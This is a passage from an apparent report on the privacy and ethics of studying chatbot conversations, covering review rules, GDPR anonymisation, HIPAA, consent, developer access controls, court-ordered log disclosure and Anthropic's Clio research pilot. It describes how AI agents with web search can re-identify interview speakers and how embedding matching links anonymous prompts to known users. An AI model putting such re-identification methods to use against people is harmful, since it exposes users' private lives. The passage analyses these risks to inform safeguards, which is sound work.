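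Facebook's emotional contagion study shows how a partnership between a company and a university can avoid ethics review. For a week in 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 people saw, then measured the emotional tone of what they wrote. Cornell University's IRB decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had access only to results. The paper, published in 2014, treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern, acknowledging that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

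The same reasoning could apply to studies that use Clio. Outside researchers who receive only descriptions and counts of groups may not be studying human subjects in the regulatory sense, because they never obtain anyone's identifiable information. Withholding conversations from them protects users, but it can also mean the study isn't reviewed by the one independent committee that might have examined it.

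Review also achieves little if researchers can ignore it. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, for example. For some comments, a model first inferred the age, sex, location and politics of the person being replied to from their earlier posts. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators objected publicly, the researchers decided not to publish.

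### Which developers' studies had ethics review?

AI developers report ethics review inconsistently. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT through a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 participants and an automated search for emotional cues in more than three million real conversations. The abstract of their paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describes only the trial as IRB-approved. The Common Rule would make roughly the same distinction, because the trial changed what participants did and the conversation analysis used existing records.

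Research that only analyses existing records can still undergo ethics review. Harvard's institutional review board approved *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study in which OpenAI staff and academic economists analysed conversation data. A company can also set up its own board, as Microsoft has done for its research division.

Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the final study designs for the 2026 pilot against its standards for internal research. These teams probably understand Clio better than a university committee would, but they work for the company whose product the researchers were studying. Anthropic also relies on study design and approval to address harms to groups, as opposed to individuals. An IRB might not address those harms, because under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

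### Is a person's identity "readily ascertained"?

A company outside the Common Rule can still use it as a standard, though some of its definitions now apply very differently. Its *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) defines a human subject as someone a researcher gathers information from by interacting with them, or whose *identifiable private information* a researcher uses. Interviews that Claude conducts for researchers meet the first condition, assuming those chats count as interaction. Conversations that people had for their own purposes can meet only the second.

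Most of those conversations are private under the rule, because people provide information for a specific purpose and reasonably expect that it will not become public. They are identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator" or is attached to the information. The University of Wisconsin–Madison advises its researchers that a dataset may be identifiable if it contains details such as occupation, employer or diagnosis.

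In the past, researchers could often meet this standard by giving up the key that linked codes to names. *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018), guidance from OHRP, the federal office that oversees the rule, allows data to count as non-identifiable if the researchers have agreed never to receive the key. But an agent with web search does not need the key to identify people. Most people would say that Li matched interviews to publications "readily", since each match took about four minutes.

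However, researchers have traced only a small share of Anthropic's interview transcripts to the people interviewed. A developer cannot tell which transcripts are identifiable without trying to identify everyone, and doing that would create the identifying information the rule is meant to control. A sensible compromise would be to try to re-identify people in a sample under strict supervision, and to treat the whole collection as identifiable if more than a negligible number of attempts succeed.

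Federal agencies expected the definition of "identifiable" to become outdated, so the revised rule requires them to consult experts in re-identification and re-examine the definition within a year, then at least every four years. They must also consider whether any technologies inherently produce identifiable information, and publish a list of those that do. AI agents with web search are an obvious candidate. But four years is a long interval, because new models may be able to identify the person behind a transcript that the previous year's models could not.

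A study counts as *minimal risk* if its likely harms are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life, and boards can then review it more quickly or waive consent. If language models make it risky to post anything under a pseudonym, everyday risk rises, and a study of a more dangerous dataset could count as minimal risk. Boards should probably compare participants' risk in the study with the risk they would face if they weren't in it.

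### Do the exemptions still work?

The Common Rule exempts many low-risk studies from full review. Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets out three ways for interview research to qualify. A study qualifies if the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them. It also qualifies if disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If neither applies, the study can qualify through a *limited review*, in which an IRB checks whether the researchers adequately protect privacy and confidentiality.

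The invented vet told her interviewer that Claude had once given her the cattle dose for a ewe. Removing her name would not meet the first condition, because a search could match her to her talk. The interview may not meet the second condition either, since a client might think less of a vet who relies on such a tool. It would therefore need at least limited review, and a board would have to ask how her confidentiality would be maintained if full transcripts were posted on a public website. The plan might still be acceptable if she had clearly given up confidentiality, but the board would then have to examine her consent.

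A separate exemption covers *secondary research*, meaning research on information collected for another purpose, such as chatbot logs. One version applies if the researcher records the information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, and does not contact or re-identify the people concerned. This works well for a study that produces only totals but badly for one that publishes transcripts, because the researcher's promise not to identify anyone does not bind the people who download them.

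Another version relies on *broad consent*, in which people agree in advance that their identifiable information may be stored and used in future research. UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* explains that an IRB must still do a limited review and confirm that each new study falls within what people agreed to. A chatbot's terms of service, which let a company reuse conversations for research, resemble broad consent without the IRB review.

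### What European law counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, whoever funds their research. It covers *personal data*, information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on the boundary between the two. Details may change, since the draft was open for public consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

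Identifying someone, under the draft, does not require a name. It means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The draft offers three tests, and data that passes all of them is safely anonymous. The vet's chatbot conversation, in which she mentioned her talk and her levodopa, would fail each one:

| Test | What it requires | Why the vet's conversation fails |
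|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details belongs to only one person | Only one user is a vet in her port who studies liver fluke |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the record to information about the same person elsewhere | A conference programme describes her talk |
| No inference | Nobody can learn something specific and meaningful about a person from the data | The question about levodopa suggests Parkinson's disease |

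A conclusion is meaningful only if it depends on the person's own data and could affect their rights or interests. The draft suggests checking this by comparing what someone could infer with and without the person's records, the same comparison used to define differential privacy. A finding about vets in general would therefore be acceptable, because it doesn't depend on any one vet's records.

Data that fails a test can still be anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant. To judge that chance, the publisher considers which means of identification someone is "reasonably likely" to use, taking into account factors such as cost, time and foreseeable improvements in technology. The EDPB expects agentic AI to reduce both cost and time, so data that was anonymous when a company released it can become personal data again. The company is then accountable for whatever it still does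 with that data.

Under the draft, a publisher that handles records together should also treat the whole dataset as personal data, even if only some of the people in it are identifiable. On that reading, Anthropic's entire file of 1,250 transcripts would be personal data if Wen and Li's matches for 43 speakers are right. Publishing it would not automatically be unlawful, because the participants had consented, but any covered by the GDPR would keep their legal rights over the transcripts.

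According to the draft, companies should avoid calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Anthropic's terms for later interviews use "de-identified" for responses it may publish. The word seems fair for a short quotation attributed to a "Grad student, United States", but misleading for a transcript like the ones in the first release.

Anthropic says it assesses releases from Clio against the draft's three tests, which is a more demanding goal than removing names. But its threat model covers only background knowledge that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, who often know private facts. A publisher does not have to consider all of them in every case, but anyone can download a public release, so the vet's neighbour is a relevant attacker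 under the draft. Anthropic's test would not account for some of what the neighbour knows.

### Whose ability to identify people matters?

A coded file can be personal data for the company that holds the key to its codes and anonymous for someone who receives a copy. The EU's highest court confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, replaced their identities with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had not told the shareholders and creditors that it would share their comments with Deloitte.

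The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify people. But the original collector's duty to disclose who will receive the data depends on whether the collector could identify people when it collected the data. The Single Resolution Board, which sent pseudonymised comments to Deloitte, could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. The court also held that a person's opinions relate to that person by their nature, without further analysis. This is relevant to interviews about how people feel about AI, which consist largely of opinions.

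The first part of the ruling might let a developer share coded transcripts with a university as anonymous data. The EDPB's draft supports this in principle, because it judges an independent research institute by the institute's own means of identifying people, but a contractor following the developer's instructions by the developer's means. However, the institute's means include hiring someone else to identify the speakers and, presumably, running an AI agent. A contract that forbids identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. If the institute could pass the transcripts to somebody able to identify the speakers, the data may be personal for the institute too.

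The ruling therefore helps more with sharing grouped results than with sharing transcripts. In either case, a developer that collects identifiable data should tell users at the outset who will receive the data.

### The IQVIA fines

The Italian data protection authority applied these ideas in September 2026, when it fined the Italian subsidiary of IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over a database covering about a million patients of 800 general practitioners. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), IQVIA claimed the data was anonymous. But each patient had a permanent code that linked their diagnoses, prescriptions and tests over time, alongside their sex, birth year and location. The authority found that someone could use this combination to single out patients and potentially re-identify them.

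Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, adds that IQVIA had cited a low risk score from a k-anonymity assessment. The authority replied that such a score is based on only some of the attributes and can leave people exposed. It also did not accept the SRB ruling as a defence, because IQVIA had designed the whole data flow and was not merely a recipient. It held that the ability to re-identify people was enough, whether or not the company meant to use it.

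The most obvious failure involved doctors' free-text notes, which contained identifying details. IQVIA had not checked what its software extracted, so the database directly identified about 3,370 patients and included health information for about 3,080 of them.

The French regulator, CNIL, had reached a similar conclusion in May. Its *Health data* (2026) reports a €5 million fine against IQVIA's French subsidiary, whose databases covered tens of millions of people. CNIL fined the company mainly for breaking the conditions of the databases' authorisation, but first had to reject the company's argument, based on the SRB ruling, that the data was anonymous.

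A chatbot company's stored conversations resemble these databases because an account code connects years of activity and the text is full of personal detail. The decisions do not prohibit research on such data, and the Italian authority gave IQVIA 120 days to comply with the law if it wanted to continue its work. The decisions suggest that a developer should assume its stored conversations are personal data and find a legal basis for studying them. However, both cases concerned structured medical records, and Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserved the right to appeal against the Italian decision.

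### HIPAA's two routes

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It generally does not cover what people tell a consumer chatbot about their health, but developers sometimes borrow its standards. HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify a record.

Under the *safe harbor* route, an organisation deletes 18 types of identifier, including names, email addresses, most places smaller than a state, and all dates about the patient except years. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient. The route is inexpensive and predictable, but it suits structured records better than stories. It would remove the vet's port but leave her job, the sheep and the levodopa. The list ends with "any other unique identifying" characteristic, which a careful editor could take to include her study. Official guidance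 says that knowing about research on re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge. An organisation could therefore follow this route without considering AI agents.

Under *expert determination*, a qualified person must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, even if the recipient combines the record with other reasonably available information. This route can adapt to new technology, since an expert assessing a public release today would have to consider AI agents with web search. But the law sets no numerical limit on the risk, and the organisation chooses the expert. The IQVIA case shows why the choice of expert matters. According to Hennis, the company had commissioned its favourable risk assessments from another firm in its own group.

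### What would informed consent have to say?

If a developer cannot make a transcript safe without making it useless for research, it may ask the speaker to accept the risk. The Common Rule sets a useful minimum for such a request. Researchers must begin with the key facts a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. They must explain the purpose, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and how far they will protect the confidentiality of identifying records, and make clear that people can refuse or stop without penalty. They must also say whether they might remove identifiers and reuse the data without asking again.

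Re-identification by AI is now a foreseeable risk, so a request to publish interviews like Anthropic's would have to say something like this:

> We will publish your full interview on a public website. We will remove your name, but we cannot promise that you will stay anonymous. Someone could use AI to work out who you are from what you say about your work. In an earlier study of this kind, researchers appear to have traced about one speaker in 30, and a higher share of the scientists. Tracing people this way will probably get easier. Once people have copied the file, we cannot get it back. You can take part without agreeing to publication, and you can read your transcript before you decide.

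The last sentence matters because people cannot judge the risk of an interview they have not yet given. Li argues that developers who cannot make people anonymous should at least give them realistic expectations, and that advising them to leave out identifying information does not do this.

### Can someone agree to a risk nobody can estimate?

There is a good case for relying on consent. Adults often accept risks that nobody can calculate, such as the risk of speaking to a journalist under their own name. A company that withholds their words to protect them makes that choice for them. Some people want the public to know how AI has affected their work. Published transcripts also let outsiders check a developer's conclusions.

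The Personal Genome Project, which began at Harvard in the 2000s, shows that consent of this kind is possible. Volunteers agreed to publish their DNA sequences and medical details without a promise of anonymity, and they had to pass a test on the risks before joining. When Sweeney and colleagues later identified many of the participants from their postcodes and birth dates, this did not break any promise the project had made. But such a project attracts people who are unusually comfortable with exposure, so studying them may teach researchers little about everyone else.

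Consent is weakest as a safeguard when the danger comes from technology that does not yet exist. A participant in 2025 could not have known what models would do in 2026, and probably nobody could have told her. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal achieves little once strangers have copied the file. Payment can also make people less careful, a particular concern on crowdwork platforms. A participant also cannot consent for a colleague she criticises or a stranger whom a model wrongly names as the speaker.

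A developer can mostly avoid having to estimate the risk of re-identification by asking people whether they would agree to publication with their name at the top. Someone who says yes has accepted the worst likely outcome, so it matters much less whether the chance of it is 3% or 50%. If they say no, they are relying on anonymity that the developer cannot guarantee, so the developer can include their answers in its statistics but should not publish the transcript. This would make published collections smaller and less candid, which seems acceptable if it avoids misleading people. A person's consent does not settle what the developer owes to third parties, so an editor should still remove details about them.

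Consent is much less practical for ordinary conversations. If a developer asked millions of users before each study, those with the most sensitive conversations would probably refuse more often, so the results would understate the uses that outsiders most need to know about. Both systems allow some research without consent. An IRB can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable, and the GDPR allows companies to rely on their "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on users. The EDPB counts it in a company's favour if the company anonymises the data immediately and deletes the originals. A developer that keeps the originals has to justify the study in other ways, including by showing who can read them.

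## What protects users from the developer itself?

Most of the attackers described so far have to infer who wrote a text. The developer usually knows already, because it holds the user's account and past conversations, and it can run its most capable models on everything it stores. Users' protection therefore depends on how much data the developer keeps, who can access it, and whether anyone outside the company can verify this.

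### Can a developer recognise someone who hides their account?

Some people use an anonymising proxy, which forwards their prompts to a chatbot without their account or internet address, but the developer still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could match this text to earlier conversations by known users. They call the test PromptAnonBench.

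The researchers used two collections of real conversations, with personal details removed by software. SWE-Chat records programmers working with AI coding agents, and after filtering it had 3,989 conversations from 146 people. WildChat, which covers general chatbot use, had about 172,500 from roughly 25,000 people. The researchers treated the latest quarter of each collection as anonymous and gave the simulated developer earlier conversations labelled by user. In the simplest attack, the developer compared embeddings and attributed each anonymous conversation to whoever wrote the most similar labelled one. Some anonymous users had no earlier conversations, so the developer also had to decide when not to name anyone.

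The researchers set the cutoff so that the attack wrongly identified at most 10% of the newcomers as known users. At that cutoff, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known programmers and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing did so for no more than 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users. The programmer result comes from only about 30 people, who may be easy to recognise because they keep returning to the same project.

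The WildChat result is too unreliable for identifying people in bulk. If a proxy served equal numbers of known users and newcomers, the developer could wrongly recognise about as many newcomers as it correctly recognised known users. Matching would also be harder for a real developer because it would have to search millions of accounts, but its histories would still contain personal details that could help.

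Recent conversations were more useful to the attacker than old ones. More history did not reliably help, and sometimes reduced success because it added more possible authors. A developer that deletes everything after 30 days therefore still has the most useful month of data on anyone who keeps using their account. Deletion gives much better protection to someone who has switched entirely to a proxy, because the developer soon has nothing left to compare.

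Rewriting the prompts made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that changes writing style and another that replaces names and removes quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. They point out that the attack succeeds if it links any one of a person's conversations, so a defence has to disguise all of them. Another method, which replaces words at random under a formal privacy guarantee, made the conversations unintelligible, but the attack still identified about 40% to 50% of the programmers.

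Removing account codes from the conversations researchers receive protects users only if the company also restricts access to any identified histories it keeps in another database. Anyone who can open both may be able to match some of the conversations to the users who wrote them.

### Who can open a conversation?

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all conversations with its most capable models. The change affected business customers with *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these customers' stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access.

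Such rules should stop employees from reading conversations out of curiosity, but an approved reviewer could still misuse what they read. The log would help the company investigate if someone other than the reviewer checks it.

The published rules have become less specific. The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed access only if a conversation was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. It also said reviewers' tools prevented copying and downloading. The current version mentions flagged content only as an example and leaves out the restriction on copying. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but a customer cannot tell from the page. Both versions describe protections for these business customers, not for people on consumer plans.

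Developers can also separate research from enforcement. A safety team has to identify accounts to ban them, but a researcher studying how vets use chatbots does not need to know which vet wrote what. Keeping the two apart prevents a researcher from using an investigator's tools to look someone up. Anthropic uses a separate version of Clio for safety work. But both teams study the same stored conversations, so the separation depends on permissions that the company can change.

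### Studying conversations that no researcher reads

In OpenAI's fixed-label study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers received only the labels that models gave to users' messages, never the messages themselves. The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations, and the models labeled one message from each. They also read up to ten earlier messages, since a request like "10 more" can't be understood without context.

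This prevents the most obvious intrusion, an employee reading about someone's illness or marriage. But Chatterji and colleagues describe measures against "accidental access", such as software that does not display the text, which leaves open whether a determined employee could get around them. Labels can also be sensitive. If a company attaches "health" to an account often enough, it has a record of that person's concerns even if nobody has read their messages.

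The method also makes mistakes harder to find. The researchers could not read the messages, so they checked the models' labels against human judgements of public WildChat conversations. But people who agree to publish their chats may write differently from those who expect privacy. Anthropic's team checked Clio's summaries against 200 real conversations. This gives better evidence of accuracy, but staff had to read what those users wrote.

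The study excluded deleted conversations and users who opted out of model training, said they were under 18, or deleted their accounts. These exclusions respect people's choices, but they probably remove some of the most private uses of ChatGPT from the statistics.

To compare usage across occupations, the researchers used a *data clean room*, a system in which two parties can run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A vendor supplied job and education details from public sources for about 130,000 ChatGPT users. Six of the paper's authors, and then the vendor, had to approve each query. The vendor allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users, so 99 anaesthetists would have to be counted in a broader group such as "medical professionals". It deleted the employment data when the study ended.

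The clean room kept the researchers from seeing any individual's job alongside their use of ChatGPT. But the employment details came from elsewhere, which shows how much a developer can add to what users tell it. A company with account details can look up a user's career without first having to work out who they are, as an outside attacker would.

### Hardware that the operator cannot look inside

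Google has built a system that relies less on staff following rules. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company uses it to study Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Google wanted to know what people record, such as business meetings or notes to themselves, without reading the transcripts.

The system uses *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a computer that encrypt their memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. They can also produce evidence of exactly which program is running. For users who have agreed to help improve the app, the process has four steps:

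1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it.
2. A key service, itself inside protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A small language model in the protected hardware assigns the transcript to a topic.
4. Another program adds up the topics, adds noise for differential privacy, and releases the totals to Google.

The phone uploads data only if the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log. This prevents Google from secretly giving one user weaker rules than everyone else. Outsiders can compile the published code and check that it matches the programs in the log. The key service also records how often the system has used each upload. Cheu and colleagues designed it so that wiping that record would also destroy the keys, so Google cannot reset the count and query the same transcripts again.

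Analysts can change the question the language model answers, but the noise protects the totals even if the new question is designed to single somebody out. Lagzdin and Ramage call this a guarantee for each user at ε = 1, but the system's technical paper states it only for each upload.

Some trust remains necessary. The system's protection depends on the chip maker not colluding with Google. An operator might learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the timing of the programs or their patterns of memory use, and Cheu and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. Outsiders also cannot verify that the system deletes uploads by its set deadline.

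Recorder is also an easier case than a chatbot, because transcription happens on the phone and Google needs the text only for the study. A chatbot company ordinarily receives every conversation to answer it. Secure hardware could still keep the company's analysts from seeing the text, but users would have to trust the company with the original copy unless the chatbot also ran in similar hardware.

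### When a court asks for the logs

Internal rules restrict employees, but a court can require the company to give stored conversations to someone else. This happened to OpenAI in the copyright case the *New York Times* filed in 2023. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT logs to check whether the chatbot had reproduced their articles and to rebut OpenAI's claim that they had "hacked" it to manufacture evidence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case* (2025).

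The dispute began over the deletion of logs. In June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein said that OpenAI had to continue preserving them despite its objections about users' privacy, Law360 reported. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she refused to reconsider on 2 December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users would be at risk given the de-identification and a protective order restricting use of the logs. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

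OpenAI had proposed searching the logs itself and handing over only conversations involving the publishers' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The court rejected this proposal, which would have exposed far fewer users but required the publishers to trust their opponent's search.

The protective order matters because a lawyer who misuses the logs could face penalties, unlike a stranger who downloads a public file. De-identification is less reassuring. Ko and colleagues tested an agent with web access on masked ChatGPT logs from their own research group of at most 12 people. From 1,916 sessions, they selected 30 conversations that raised privacy concerns. The agent correctly named one person and only partly narrowed down the rest. The test is too small to estimate a rate for ordinary users, but even a very low rate can affect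 many people in a large collection. If someone could identify the writer of one log in 10,000, that would be about 2,000 of the 20 million logs.

The publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026. They accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it could search them for the publishers' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also said OpenAI had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). OpenAI rejected the accusations and said it was protecting its users (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

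A company cannot hand over conversations it no longer has, so deleting them quickly is a strong protection against future demands. But this works only until a court orders the company to stop deleting. A user who relied on a deletion policy in early 2025 could not have known that a copyright dispute would override it.

### Five years for some users, no stored copy for others

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended storage to five years for people on consumer plans who let the company train models on their conversations, and left it at 30 days for those who refuse. Anthropic presented training as a choice users can change at any time. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the update as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the company may now train on conversations unless users turn the setting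 off.

A conversation from late 2025 could remain in storage until late 2030. During that time, a court could demand it, a thief could steal it, or someone could use a much better model to identify the user. Anthropic says keeping data longer supports model development and safety work. Even if that justifies the longer period, many people who agree to training probably don't think they are also agreeing to more years of risk.

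Large organisations have obtained much stronger terms. Many, particularly in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026. In September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems check recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons, and alert the customer's staff.

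The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain no prompts or responses and that no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations. Neither company keeps a copy after transferring the data to the customer's storage. But customers have to choose these protections, and Anthropic offers customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options.

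OpenAI previewed a similar system two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says it would learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and a customer who wanted to appeal could choose to share the conversation. The one exception is apparent child sexual abuse material, which the law requires OpenAI to report, so it keeps flagged images for manual review.

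These systems suggest that developers can look for misuse across many conversations without storing them all where their staff can read them. The same arrangement would be hard to offer to individuals. A bank's security team can investigate a suspicious employee, but alerts about a scammer's personal account would go to the scammer. A developer could still encrypt consumers' conversations and let staff open only those that an automated system flags.

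Customer-held storage protects a business from the developer more than it protects the person typing. If an employee uses Claude at work to ask about an illness, her employer may now hold the conversation. This storage also limits research. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's access to the content is restricted to automated safety monitoring, so its usage studies would presumably miss the organisations that use the system, including the large banks that helped design it.

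### What can outsiders check?

Some of these safeguards produce evidence that someone outside the company can examine. Others amount to a promise.

| Safeguard | What someone else can check | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on staff access | Eligible business customers can get logs of access to their data | That the logs are complete and the rules for consumers are as strict |
| Separating research from enforcement | Published descriptions of the two systems | That permissions match the descriptions |
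| Classification without a human reader | OpenAI's published prompts and its labels for 100,000 public messages | That nobody read the private messages |
| Clean room | The data partner reviews every query | That both companies followed their rules |
| Deletion deadlines | Very little, unless a court investigates | That no copy remains |
| Secure hardware | The published code and evidence that the hardware is running it | The chip maker, and that nobody exploits the remaining weaknesses |
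| Storage held by the customer | The customer's own keys, access settings and storage logs | That the developer keeps no other copy |

Secure hardware offers the public the strongest evidence, though most users would have to rely on experts to examine the code. Customers that hold their own keys can check a lot, but only about their own data. People on consumer plans, including most people likely to ask a chatbot about their health or relationships, mostly have to trust the company's claims.

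An independent auditor could test some of these promises without reading users' conversations. The auditor could create test accounts, wait until the deletion deadline has passed, and then ask staff with the highest level of access to try to recover the conversations. The auditor could also ask an employee without permission to try to open a test conversation, then check whether the log recorded the attempt. These tests might miss a forgotten backup, but they would give users some evidence beyond the privacy policy.

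## Can outside researchers study usage without reading conversations?

An auditor can check how a company stores conversations without learning what people do in them, but outsiders who want to study usage have mostly had to rely on the company's own reports. In 2026 Anthropic tried a compromise in which outside researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them about each conversation, and the researchers received only grouped results. No one has reported identifying a user from those results, but the researchers could not check whether Claude had answered correctly, and Anthropic kept control of much of the process.

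### How the pilot worked

Three groups took part in the pilot. A Stanford laboratory that works on language technology studied how people divide work with Claude. An Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information looked at how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic chose groups that had expertise it lacked, and that it already knew and trusted to cope with the flaws of a pilot.

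The work began in February 2026 and went through six steps:

1. Each group proposed a study and wrote the questions that Claude would answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped to put the questions into a form that Clio could process.
2. Anthropic ran Clio with these questions on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. The groups could compare the results with the conversations themselves and revise their questions.
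3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final designs.
4. Anthropic ran each study on its own servers, using a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied sessions with Claude Code from before and after the release of a new model.
5. Anthropic staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed some.
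6. The groups received the remaining descriptions and counts, and had about 60 days to analyse them and send Anthropic a draft.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described Clio. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company.

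In the fifth step, Anthropic redacted or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's, which covered 3.0% to 4.3% of each study's conversations. Anthropic said it did this because the clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. It does not report removing anything to protect a user's privacy, so either the earlier layers had already caught everything or the reviewers missed what was left.

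Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford study (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes what was left out more broadly, as conversations that broke the company's usage policies. If that description is right, the data understates misuse. Anthropic has published the files the groups received, so anyone can check them for prohibited uses.

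### What would count as a privacy failure?

Before publishing the files, Anthropic wrote a threat model, which sets out what an attacker might try to learn and what the attacker might already know. It counts some discoveries as harms and dismisses others:

| What an attacker might show | Does Anthropic count it as a privacy harm? |
|---|---|
| A named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude | Yes |
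| An identifiable person probably has a serious illness | Yes |
| Members of one local congregation share a sensitive trait | Yes |
| A recognisable company is planning an unannounced product | Yes, though mainly as a breach of commercial confidentiality |
| Some Claude users are looking for jobs | No |
| Many users want advice on cheating on their partners | No |
| Many unrelated users run a particular coding tool | No, unless this exposes a person, small group or organisation |
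| Planted conversations made a topic look more common than it is | No, this is a problem for the research |

These distinctions are mostly sensible. If a company could treat any embarrassing pattern as a privacy problem, it would have an excuse to withhold the findings the public most needs.

In the threat model, the attacker has all the published data and knows how Clio works, which questions the researchers asked and how many conversations they sampled. The attacker can also use the open web, public records, other chat collections and their own conversations with Claude. This is a demanding standard because it doesn't rely on keeping the method secret.

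The threat model's main gap is still that it leaves out information only a partner or colleague would know. It also treats malicious researchers and planted conversations as minor risks, though Annamalai and colleagues consider planted conversations a much more serious risk.

### Two weeks of attacks by Imperial College London

Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if they needed it. According to Anthropic, they could not re-identify any user or find any violation of the threat model.

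They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Some software adds its own text to every conversation it sends to Claude. When many people use the same software, Claude can repeat distinctive phrases from that text in the cluster's description. A minimum cluster size does not prevent this, because the software may have many users.

Anthropic thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to be exposed in this way, because many unrelated people would have to use it and the samples excluded business customers. But Clio counts accounts and cannot determine whether their owners are unrelated. If enough employees of one firm used an internal tool through their personal accounts, their conversations could form a cluster that appeared to come from unrelated people.

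For future studies, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and to change how Clio writes descriptions so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases. It will also try the auditors' linking method on new data before releasing the data. The higher minimum will limit research because it will hide more of the small groups in which unusual uses of Claude first appear.

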